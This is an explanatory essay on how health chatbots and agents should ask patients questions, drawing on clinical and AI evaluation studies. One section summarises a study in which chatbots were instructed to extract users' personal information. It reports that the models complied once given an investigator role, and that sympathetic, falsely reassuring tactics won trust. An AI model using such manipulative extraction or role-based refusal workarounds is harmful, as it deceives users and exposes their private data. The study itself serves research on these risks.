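Many doctors avoid asking about suicide because they are afraid of putting the idea into a patient's head. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German primary care doctors in which 23% said they wouldn't assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients for this reason. In an English survey of 103 general practitioners, a third thought such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm. Even people who say they don't believe this can still worry about it. In *Practitioners’ perspective*, a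 study of cancer-care staff, one participant disagreed on a questionnaire that asking could give patients the idea, but admitted in an interview to worrying that it might.

Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers, published between 2001 and 2013, on whether asking people about suicide increases suicidal thoughts. None reported a statistically significant increase. In one of the largest studies, researchers asked 1,172 high-school students about suicide and gave another 1,170 a survey without sensitive questions. Two days later, the students who had been asked about suicide were less distressed than the others.

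Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts, but the evidence is weaker because several of the 13 papers tested telephone counselling or a school education programme. If people got better after counselling, the counselling is a more likely cause than the questions about suicide.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions about harm. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined the results of 13 articles and found no significant harm. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, combined 18 studies and found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts, of 0.13 standard deviations. Some of their results compare the same people before and after being asked, so part of the reduction may be the improvement that people in distress often show with time. Polihronis,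 Cloutier and colleagues used a stricter test, combining eight studies that compared people who had been asked with people who hadn't. They found no significant effect in either direction on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, and called for more trials with a low risk of bias. The reviews therefore support asking because it does no detectable harm on average, not because it is therapeutic.

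Some people can react badly to questions about suicide or self-harm even when the average reaction shows no harm. Dazzi and colleagues describe interviews with 63 people who had a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Afterwards 36 felt better and 14 felt worse, mostly because the interview reminded them of their difficulties or made them ashamed. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* studied people at high risk who answered frequent short surveys in daily life. Some said the surveys started or intensified their suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within hours, and nobody reported that it led to suicidal plans or behaviour.

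The evidence closest to a typed chat comes from a study of children aged about 8 to 12. According to the National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, Hennefield and colleagues sent 192 children an online questionnaire for a year, weekly if they had a history of suicidal thoughts and monthly if they didn't. Repeated asking didn't make children in either group more likely to answer yes. But the study had no comparison group of children who weren't asked, and Hennefield and colleagues are careful not to claim that asking carries no risk.

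An agent has little reason to avoid asking about suicide for fear of planting the idea, although a question worded to invite a "no" may well get one. The bigger concern is having nothing to offer someone who says yes. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A helpline number is much less than a psychiatrist would provide, but the person can call it immediately.

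### What people tell chatbots

Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether chatbots make sensitive questions easier by removing the fear of disapproval, as some people hope. The Decision Lab's *Why do human-like AI chats make us overshare and obey?* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to discuss mental health symptoms when they believed the interviewer was automated, although humans were secretly controlling it. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes the opposite result, in which participants told a chatbot more about themselves, and found it more supportive, when they thought it was a person. Perhaps people want to avoid judgement when they describe symptoms and to feel understood when they talk about everyday life, but this is only a guess.

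People asked in advance expect to be more cautious with chatbots about sensitive health topics. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine using a chatbot for two health conditions, one more sensitive than the other, from a set ranging from anaemia to eating disorders. Participants were less inclined to use the chatbot for the more sensitive condition, but their willingness to use it and confide in it depended more on how useful and how risky they thought chatbots were. In *Tapping into Key Drivers*, a similar survey of 216 people, participants also said they would be less likely to give ChatGPT more revealing health information.

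Both studies measured what people expected to do, but in a real conversation, a chatbot that keeps asking can get people to reveal a great deal.

### Chatbots instructed to extract personal information

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three open models with one of four sets of instructions. Participants consented to try out a chatbot without knowing that the study was about extracting personal information. They were told afterwards and could then withdraw their data.

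The benign version had no special instructions. The direct version asked for personal details at every turn, and the "user-benefits" version first helped with the user's request and then asked. The "reciprocal" version also offered sympathy, told short stories about people in similar situations, and assured users of confidentiality. The models refused when simply told to ask for personal information but complied when the prompt gave them a role such as investigator or detective.

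| Chatbot | Personal information obtained | Conversations in which users expressed discomfort | Confirmed cases of fake details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | Not given | 3 |
| Direct | Most | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefits | About as much as direct | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Less than direct, more than benign | None | 4 |

The confirmed cases of faking come from a sample of 70 people who admitted giving false details. Zhan and colleagues could check 41 of these people against the recruitment platform's records or obvious signs in the chat, and 40 had given false details.

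Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal approach the most effective because people trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot and seldom gave it false answers. It obtained significantly less information than the other two malicious versions, so someone who wants a lot of data might still prefer the direct version.

The researchers also tried a form, which asked for personal details before the chat in return for a more personalised conversation. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on the form, and 6% answered every question. Of those who talked to the malicious chatbots, over 90% disclosed something and over 80% answered every request. Part of the gap arises because people can easily skip an optional form, whereas ignoring a question in a chat feels rude. That pressure to reply is a good reason for an agent to say that the user can skip a question.

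People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. They mentioned health conditions and income less often, so the study is better evidence about identifying details than about information people guard closely. The models were also small or old by today's standards, although the largest obtained the most information.

People objected most to questions that were unrelated to what they wanted. One participant asked for help with changing jobs, and the chatbot asked for their name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills, and had to repeat the request to bring the conversation back to it. Explaining the reason for the questions, as clinicians habitually do, would have exposed the problem, because no honest reason would have satisfied the user.

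The reciprocal chatbot is harder to guard against because it is sympathetic, avoids judgement and reassures users about confidentiality, as good doctors learn to do. Users can't tell from the conversation whether the reassurance is true, so their high ratings of a warm agent are poor evidence that it deserves their trust. The same caution applies to patients' ratings of AMIE on confidentiality. An agent should therefore promise only what its operator actually does with the data, even if a vaguer promise would get fuller answers.

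### Changing an answer afterwards

People can also decide what to share after they have answered. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a subject on which many have something to hide. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group submitted the transcript unchanged, and the second could edit it freely first. The third could also edit it, but a language model highlighted details that might identify the participant and offered to replace each with a label or something vaguer, such as "young adult" for "18 years old".

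When participants edited their transcripts freely, the number of identifying details rose by 2.6% on average, because some people used the chance to explain themselves further. With suggestions from the model, the number fell by 41.2%. The quality of the answers didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the researchers lost very little by letting people remove their names and employers.

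Yet the two editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy. The average rating was 3.92 out of 5 with free editing and 4.08 with suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. A button that lets users edit or delete their messages may therefore reassure them without making them safer, unless it comes with suggestions about what to remove.

The study also shows how hard it is to give users real control. The researchers asked participants in both editing groups for permission to also keep the original transcripts, and everyone agreed. This was reasonable for a study of editing, but a commercial agent that keeps the original after a user removes something hasn't given the user much choice.

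### A user who can't sleep

Suppose someone writes, "I keep waking up at 3 a.m. and I'm exhausted. What can I do?" Alcohol and low mood are common causes of poor sleep, so the agent has a good reason to ask about them.

Without asking permission, a conversational agent might respond to a request for sleep advice with, "How much alcohol do you drink, and have you been feeling depressed?" The user may not see the connection to sleep and may feel accused of something. The reply is also a compound question.

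An agent might ask permission only as a formality by saying, "To help you better, I need to ask a few personal questions. Is that OK?" This sounds considerate but gives the user little basis for a decision. The user doesn't know what the subjects are, and "need" implies that refusing will lead to worse advice or none. Most people will say yes because that is the quickest way to get help. Their "yes" hardly counts as agreement to discuss a subject the question didn't mention, such as depression.

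The third version gives the user a real choice:

"Waking in the early hours is often linked to alcohol in the evening or low mood. I can ask you about either, or just give you general advice about sleep. This chat will stay in your history, so you may want to leave out anything you wouldn't want someone else to read."

The user now knows both subjects and why the agent is raising them, and can accept one and decline the other. They lose little by refusing, because the agent has already offered something useful instead. The last sentence covers how the answer will be used later, though it would have to match how the service works. If the company also trains its models on conversations, mentioning only the chat history would be misleading.

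If the user says they are happy to talk about alcohol, the agent could ask, "What do you usually drink in the evenings?" If they prefer the general advice, the agent can explain how alcohol and low mood affect sleep and let them draw their own conclusions. It shouldn't ask the same questions again two messages later.

This version is longer than the other two, and someone who wants a quick tip may find it fussy. An agent that asked permission before every question would be tiresome, but asking is worthwhile when the agent introduces a sensitive subject that the user hasn't mentioned. If the user had written, "I've been drinking more since my divorce and now I can't sleep", the agent could ask about the drinking directly.

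If a user hints at suicidal thoughts, for example by writing that they lie awake thinking everyone would be better off without them, general advice about sleep is no longer enough. The agent should say why it is concerned and ask directly about suicide. The user can still decline to answer, but the agent should give them details of a crisis service either way.

Partner violence is harder for an agent to ask about. Sleep disorders are on WHO's list, so a doctor alone with this user would have grounds to ask, but the agent can't meet WHO's conditions. A violent partner may be reading over the user's shoulder or may open the chat later, and asking "Are you alone?" doesn't help much if the partner is the one typing. There may also be no trained person to take over if the user discloses violence.

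WHO also recommends making information available to women without asking them anything. It suggests putting leaflets in private places such as women's washrooms, with a warning about taking them home if an abusive partner is there. Similarly, an agent discussing poor sleep could include stress and feeling unsafe at home in a list of possible causes, and offer to explain where to find help with any of them. The user can follow this up or ignore it without disclosing anything. But a partner could find a saved chat, just as they could find a leaflet, so the agent should warn about the chat history before the user replies.

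## Deciding whether to ask at all and when to stop

A neutral, well-timed question can still waste a person's time. Medicine has a rule for avoiding this, which doctors usually state for tests. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how the doctor manages the patient. Likewise, a question serves no medical purpose if the doctor would do the same thing whatever the patient said.

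The rule follows from the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced in 1975. The doctor leaves a disease untreated if it is unlikely enough and treats it without testing if it is likely enough. A test can change the decision only when the probability of disease falls between those two thresholds. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies this to children with fever in countries where malaria is common. Without a test, fever alone justifies treatment, because malaria can kill and the drugs are fairly cheap. Once a rapid test is available, the doctor first has to decide whether the result could change the treatment decision.

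Doctors in the United States had a financial reason to ask unnecessary questions. In 1995, the agency that runs Medicare began tying payment to documentation, according to *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* describes how the standards encouraged copying, pasting and "rote box-checking" because they were based on counting items. Until emergency medicine dropped the compulsory parts of the history in 2023, doctors had to complete the checklist even when nothing on it could affect the patient's care.

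A question is usually worth asking only if the answer could change what the doctor does. Safety questions qualify even though the answer is nearly always "no", because a "yes" would change the doctor's plan. Small talk about a patient's grandchildren is an exception. It won't alter the diagnosis, but it may help the patient trust the doctor enough to mention something that will. Patients also sometimes want to tell the story of an illness after the doctor has worked out what it is, and it is kind to hear them out. These exceptions matter less for an agent, because users can write as much as they like without being asked.

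### Reasons not to ask

The agent may already have the answer. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks with missing details, flags questions that the task already answers and questions that the agent repeats. *When and What to Ask* counts conversations in which the model keeps asking after it has everything it needs. According to the American College of Surgeons, US Medicare rules let doctors note that they have reviewed and verified a history recorded by the patient or staff, instead of re-entering it. An agent can likewise say "You said the pain started on Monday" and ask again only if the answer may have changed.

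Delaying action to ask questions is sometimes dangerous. Doctors may treat a lethal disease that needs quick action even when it isn't very probable, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, which uses malaria as its example. Someone who types that they have crushing chest pain and are sweating should see "call an ambulance" before any question. The agent can ask about medicines and past illnesses while the person waits for it.

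Other questions are impossible for the person to answer. Nobody can feel whether their potassium is low, and a patient who guesses may mislead the doctor.

A question may not be worth the time it takes to read and answer, any embarrassment it causes, and the interruption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the effect of an interruption on people's work depends on when it comes, so the same question can be more disruptive at one moment than at another.

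### What an answer is worth

The value of information can show whether to ask at all, as well as which question to choose:

Value of information = (expected value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now)

The agent should ask a question if the value of the information it expects to gain outweighs the drawbacks of asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, trace this idea to decision theorists in the 1960s.

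Suppose someone asks what to take for a sore knee. The standard advice is ibuprofen, which we value at 10 for most people. For someone who takes a blood thinner, it could cause serious bleeding, so we value it at −100. The cautious advice is paracetamol, which works less well but which we value at 6 for everyone. Each question asked subtracts 1.

If the user is elderly, the chance that they take a blood thinner might be 5%. Recommending ibuprofen without asking is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the agent would do better to recommend paracetamol, which is worth 6. If the agent asks and the answer is always accurate, it can recommend ibuprofen to the 95% and paracetamol to the rest, which is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8. The answer adds 3.8, so the question is worth asking.

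If the user is a 20-year-old athlete, the chance might be 0.1%. Recommending ibuprofen without asking is then worth 9.89, and a perfect answer would raise this only to about 10, so the question isn't worth asking.

| Chance of a blood thinner | Best advice without asking | Value without asking | Value with a perfect answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Paracetamol | 6 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
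| 0.1% | Ibuprofen | 9.89 | 9.996 | 0.11 |

With these numbers, a question with a burden of 1 is worth asking when the risk is between about 0.9% and 75%. The agent should recommend ibuprofen below that range and paracetamol above it, without asking. Doctors use two thresholds of this kind to decide whether to order a test. The question is most valuable at a risk of about 3.6%, where the two recommendations would be equally good if the agent didn't ask.

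Real answers are less reliable. Suppose only 70% of people on a blood thinner know they take one, and the rest say no. At a 5% risk, the value of the answer falls from 3.8 to 2.2. If only 30% know, it falls to 0.09, and the question is no longer worth asking. The agent could instead ask "Which medicines do you take?", because people are more likely to know the name on the packet than what the tablet does.

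A risk too small to justify a question may still justify a warning. "Don't take ibuprofen with a blood thinner" takes a second to read, so it can be worth including even for the athlete.

### Who sets the values

We made up the numbers in this example, and different ones can change the decision. If we valued the bleeding at −1,000 instead of −100, the answer would be worth about 1 even at a risk of 0.1%, and asking would be about as good as not asking.

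Medical researchers haven't agreed on the best way to choose such numbers either, and in practice thresholds depend partly on how individual doctors and informed patients weigh the risks and benefits, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. The original threshold model didn't explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited*.

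Most chatbots have no explicit values for the penalty on asking a question or the harm of not asking it. If annotators prefer immediate answers during training, the model in effect learns a high penalty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose letting users set the penalty, although in their experiments the researchers chose it. This makes sense because users have to answer the questions, but they can't put a value on a danger they haven't heard of. Someone who writes "just tell me what to take" has said that questions annoy them, but hasn't agreed to risk internal bleeding. The developer, with advice from doctors, is better placed to set the values for harm, and the agent can tell the user about a risk and let them decide whether to take it.

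### Letting a model judge when it knows enough

*MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models can decide when to ask and when to answer. The researchers took medical exam questions and hid everything except the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, the model could question a simulated patient or choose one of the exam's answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3 were on average 11.3% less accurate when they had the option to ask than when they had to answer immediately.

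In most cases the models asked no questions. When they did, they often asked for information the patient's record didn't contain, and then repeated the question. Deleting either the unanswerable or the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's conversations raised its accuracy by about 2 percentage points, so these exchanges seem to have interfered with its answers. Some of the unanswerable questions may still have been sensible, since the record contained only the information in an exam question.

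Li and colleagues then made the decision to ask a separate step. Before each turn, the model wrote down its reasons and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times, and gave a final answer only if its average confidence was high enough. This raised accuracy by 22.3% compared with simply having the option to ask. Both percentages are relative. On the larger set of cases, GPT-3.5's actual scores were:

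| What GPT-3.5 could do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 45.6% |
| Ask or answer, as it chose | 42.2% |
| Ask until confident enough | 50.2% |
| See the whole record | 55.8% |

The reported gain is somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried several confidence cut-offs and reported the best. Still, deciding case by case worked better than asking everyone a fixed number of questions, which lowered accuracy when the number was too high. These models are now outdated, but later methods have kept the separate decision about whether to ask.

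A confidence cut-off doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong guess. An agent that is 95% sure a user doesn't take a blood thinner should still ask before recommending ibuprofen, but an agent that has no idea whether the user prefers miles or kilometres can give both. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the cut-off with a comparison between the expected benefit of a question and the effort it takes the user to answer.

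REVOIR, the agent that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, makes the same kind of comparison. It lists what the user might want, simulates answers to several possible questions, and estimates how much each answer would improve its response. It then subtracts a penalty for the extra messages and asks only if asking still looks better than acting immediately. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. On ambiguous factual questions, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

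The calculation also shows when an agent should act before asking. If the user can easily correct a wrong answer, the agent may learn as much from the correction as from a question. Only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. But the users were simulated and supplied a correction whenever the answer was wrong.

Real people are less helpful than simulated users. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people worked with an agent that planned things like delivery routes. When the agent proposed a plan that wouldn't work, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would have fixed it. A standard simulated user did this 7% of the time. The participants were reading from notes, and someone with a real delivery to make might explain more. Even so, an agent that acts before asking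 will probably learn less from real users than from simulated ones, and some actions can't be undone.

### Stopping too soon

Premature closure, settling on a conclusion before asking enough, is a known cause of diagnostic error among doctors. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested for it in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, using questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. When a question lacked important context but had no obvious sign of danger, the models answered too soon 73 to 96% of the time. When it suggested something urgent, the rate was 5 to 36%. For example, when a patient described recurring hand tremors and little else, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice.

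Answering a low-risk question too soon may do little harm, because the user can reply with whatever the agent missed. But these questions only looked low-risk, and the missing context might have revealed a danger. The patient who blamed a sore leg on a pulled muscle would have looked low-risk too. An instruction to ask, hold back or refer the user to a doctor when uncertain reduced premature answers across all the HealthBench questions by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

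An agent can also wait too long. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, measured how often models answer too soon or too late. They divided 1,050 published case reports into about 26 observations each and revealed them one at a time. After each observation, the model being tested could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had already marked the point at which the evidence ruled out every diagnosis but the right one. Qwen3-8B, a small model, committed before that point in 99% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less often, but many kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient, or never answered.

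Reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before replying, made premature closure much worse. All seven models tested in this mode committed to an answer too soon in at least 94% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B's rate of premature closure rose from 37% to 94%, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions at higher levels of reasoning effort. They think the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether to ask a question.

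The test by Feng and colleagues presented evidence in a fixed order, so it measured when models stop but not how well they ask questions. Feng and colleagues also made models wait until the marked point before answering. This raised accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points in cases where a model had originally answered too soon.

### Chest pain in the emergency department

Agents that gather their own evidence also stop too soon. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia and never requested the blood count that would have revealed acute leukaemia.

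*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger test, based on 9,302 real visits to a Boston emergency department by patients with chest pain. The agent gets the history all at once, so it doesn't question anyone. It orders examinations and tests one at a time, sees what each costs, and decides when to make a diagnosis. The researchers tried ten models with downloadable weights on 400 of the visits. The best, Qwen3.8-27B, was correct about half the time. Depending on the model, the agents missed 24 to 45% of the conditions that needed immediate treatment, such as heart attacks and blood clots in the lung.

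Many of the mistakes came from letting a single test result decide the diagnosis. Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, can take hours to rise, so doctors often measure it more than once. When the agents missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at only one of three available troponin results. Some also took a normal result as proof that the heart was fine. Others missed clots because they never ordered the scan that would have shown them.

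Some models had the opposite problem. When a result didn't exist, the environment reported this, but they kept ordering the same test until they ran out of turns. Models with special medical training did this most. When one of them, Hulu-Med, reached the limit, two thirds of its steps had been orders for unavailable tests.

More evidence wouldn't have fixed every failure, because in 45% of the failed cases the same model also failed when it was given the whole record at once. The most accurate agent, Qwen3.8-27B, typically took only four steps and spent $105 on tests, less than any other model in the main comparison. But it missed 30% of the urgent diagnoses, while a related model that took six steps missed 24.5%, so the extra tests may well have been worth their cost.

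Four emergency doctors in China missed 34% of the urgent diagnoses in a similar set of cases, which is not far from the models' results. But the doctors were using translated records and an unfamiliar system, and each saw different cases.

### Measuring needless questions

Tang and colleagues designed planning tasks that can distinguish useful questions from needless ones without relying on anyone's opinion. The agent gets a request and some incomplete records, and the person it works for knows a few more facts. A computer program works out whether each fact could change the best plan. The researchers also included facts that sound just as important but make no difference. In one task, two vehicles have to be back at the depot by particular times, but only the first vehicle's deadline affects the plan.

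The three models that asked questions regularly, including GPT-6.1 Sol, uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the look-alikes, so they did only slightly better than an agent that couldn't tell the two apart. On most of the largest tasks, they showed no preference for the important facts over the look-alikes. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there and still found only 37% of what it needed. Across all the tasks, 58% of its first plans were unworkable, even though it planned very well when it had every fact from the start.

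This measure is rather strict because it rates a question by the answer it happened to get. An agent can't know before asking that the second vehicle's deadline is too late to affect the plan, and an earlier deadline might have changed it. The rules also forbade general questions, so the agent couldn't use the doctor's "Anything else?" to find problems it hadn't thought of.

Needless questions seem less common in health conversations. When users had already given enough context, the models that Handler and colleagues tested asked for more or referred the user elsewhere in only 3.5% of replies. This and the high rates of premature answers suggest that chatbots still asked too few questions about health in early 2026.

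### Do people mind the questions?

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Wayfinding AI, a version that a Google team designed to gather more information before settling on an answer. In the main study, 130 American adults discussed a health question of their own with both, in random order and without knowing which was which. In the conversations that participants shared, the Wayfinding AI asked a question in its first reply about 96% of the time, compared with 10% for the ordinary version.

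People preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it tailored its answers and understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which AI they would use next time. People with symptoms to explain talked to it for longer, about 5 turns instead of 3, while other conversations didn't differ significantly in length. This fits the idea that questions are most useful when the user doesn't know which facts matter.

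The screens also differed. The Wayfinding AI showed its best answer so far in a separate column next to its questions, so nobody knows how much of the preference was due to the questions and how much to the layout. The study measured people's impressions, not whether the advice was correct.

In one of three smaller studies that helped shape the design, 8 of 10 people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns before answering over one that answered immediately and then asked. In another, a chatbot asked its questions among long answers, and only 1 of 10 participants answered any of them directly. One person took them for "rhetorical questions". An agent that gives an early answer and also asks something should therefore keep the answer short and put the question where people will see it.

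### Ending the conversation

The agent can stop asking when no remaining question is worth its cost. Like a doctor, it should then summarise the story and invite corrections. For the woman with headaches, it might write:

"You've had headaches most afternoons since you changed your blood pressure tablets, and they don't wake you at night. What have I got wrong or left out?"

This wording makes a correction easier to offer than "Is that all right?" would.

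Inviting corrections matters more after an agent has asked questions, because people then check its answer less. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants accepted 52% of faulty answers unchanged if the assistant had asked questions first and 39% if it hadn't. They accepted 60% of errors connected with something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of other errors. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves. It followed the user's answer but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when the user needed it within one. A good summary should therefore repeat the user's requirements as well as their preferences, as in "You want to install it yourself, and it has to be ready within a week." Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether such a summary helps people catch mistakes.

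The agent should also do what doctors call safety-netting, which means saying what it still doesn't know, how that could change its advice, and which symptoms would make the problem urgent. With the headaches, it might say that it doesn't know the name of the new tablets or her blood pressure, that a pharmacist could check both, and that symptoms such as a sudden, severe headache or weakness on one side would need urgent care.

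When a user won't answer any more, repeating the questions is unlikely to help, but the agent can give a provisional answer that includes the missing fact as a condition. For the sore knee, it could say, "Paracetamol is the safer choice. Ibuprofen may work better, but don't take it if you're on a blood thinner such as warfarin or apixaban." If everyone knows what they take and follows the advice, this is worth the same 9.8 as a perfect answer, apart from the effort of reading it, and nobody has to disclose anything. It works less well with ten conditions instead of one, because the user has to read them all and work out which apply.

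## Scoring an agent's interview

Researchers have mostly scored agents' interviews using the forms that examiners use to grade trainee doctors. These forms are good for checking whether the trainee covered the whole history, but much less helpful for judging how the trainee worded the questions or whether all of them were necessary.

### The forms examiners use

The Royal College of Physicians in the UK examines doctors with PACES, the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) adapted the PACES mark sheet to test AMIE, Google's diagnostic system. After reviewing published criteria and interviewing OSCE examiners in Canada and India, they combined the mark sheet with a questionnaire that patients fill in about UK doctors and a list of best practices for patient-centred conversations.

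The adapted PACES form has five items on history taking, covering the presenting complaint, the systems review, past illnesses, family history and medicines. The examiner marks each from 1 ("unsystematic, unpractised, and unprofessional") to 5 ("thorough, systematic, fluent and professional"). Nine more items cover how well the interviewer explained things, dealt with the patient's concerns and looked after the patient's welfare, but no item on the form covers the type of question the interviewer asked.

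The list of best practices comes closer. Its item on gathering information has nine criteria, including asking open-ended questions, letting patients finish their answers and asking about additional concerns. But the examiner gives one mark for the whole item, so an interviewer who never asked an open question could still get "good". The criteria don't mention leading or compound questions, and the examiner can't take marks off for needless questions.

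The Master Interview Rating Scale, which some American medical schools use, grades the wording of questions separately. A student gets the top mark for question types by starting each line of questioning with an open question, then becoming more specific, and avoiding poor questions. A student who often asks leading questions or several questions at once gets the lowest mark. Other items cover repeated questions and whether the student explains a change of subject. This makes the scale a better starting point than PACES for testing agents, although the best-known studies used PACES.

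Trained examiners also disagree with each other, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that OSCEs vary in how reproducible they are. The researchers had three specialists grade each consultation and used the median mark. This keeps one unusually harsh or generous examiner from skewing the result, but it hides disagreement, because marks of 5, 5 and 2 become a 5.

Simple percentages can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two examiners each give the top mark to 90 of 100 interviews, and agree about 86 of the 100 on whether the interview deserved it. If they had given out their top marks at random, they would still have agreed about 82. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

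κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two examiners each marked down ten of the 100 interviews, but only three of these were the same. They therefore agreed on 86% of the interviews, when chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Examiners can thus agree that a group of interviews is excellent overall while disagreeing about which ones have faults, and a researcher needs to know which ones do in order to improve the agent.

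### AMIE and the actors

Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in an OSCE conducted by text chat. Twenty people acted as patients in 159 written cases. In each case, the actor consulted AMIE and one of the doctors in random order, for up to 20 minutes each, without knowing which was which. A pool of 33 specialists, who also didn't know which was which, graded the consultations. The specialists had the correct diagnosis and notes on what a very good history would have uncovered.

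The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 scales. The difference could be due to chance on the other two, which covered correctly judging the need for an in-person or video appointment and not making things up. The actors rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 scales. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which they could rate in only 46 cases.

Despite these results, another analysis in the same paper suggests that AMIE didn't take better histories than the doctors. The researchers had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' consultations. It did about as well as it had with its own transcripts, and better than the doctors in both cases. The doctors had therefore obtained about as much useful information as AMIE, and AMIE's advantage came from interpreting it. AMIE wasn't faster either, since both generally had enough information for an accurate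 list of diagnoses within the first ten turns, and the actors wrote about the same amount to each.

One plausible reason the specialists gave AMIE higher marks for history taking is that the top mark requires the interviewer to be "fluent and professional" as well as thorough. AMIE's messages were longer and better structured than the doctors', and Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have made it seem more empathetic, as if it had spent more time on each reply. The same impression could have raised its marks for history taking. AMIE's histories may also have been more complete in ways that didn't affect the diagnosis. For example, a doctor has to know about a patient's allergies before prescribing an antibiotic, even if they don't help to explain the patient's cough.

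The comparison of transcripts has its own weakness, because a model judged whether each diagnosis was right. The model's grades followed the same overall pattern as the specialists' grades, though the exact scores differed slightly.

The doctors were at a disadvantage in text chat because they had only two practice sessions and couldn't see or hear the patient. Tu and colleagues say their study doesn't represent ordinary medical practice, even by video or telephone. The actors who played the patients were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners with experience of OSCEs, so they probably understood the questions better than most patients would. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had poor English.

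### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, adults with an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston could chat with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. Another doctor watched each chat live through a shared screen.

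Of the 114 patients who started the chat, 100 finished it, and the analysis covers the 98 of those who also attended their appointment. The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and people whose main complaint concerned mental health. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and were younger on average than the clinic's other urgent patients.

Two of the people who started but didn't finish show the value of letting patients explain why they have come. During the chat, it became clear that each wanted to discuss something other than the reason the clinic had recorded for their visit. One's concern was related to pregnancy and the other's to mental health, so both had to leave the study.

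### Safety stops and corrections

The supervising doctors had to stop a chat if someone was in immediate danger, if AMIE caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation might lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of these happened. This is encouraging, but the clinic had already screened out emergencies, and AMIE sent none of these patients to emergency care. The study therefore couldn't show whether AMIE recognises an emergency during an interview. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have affected what they wrote.

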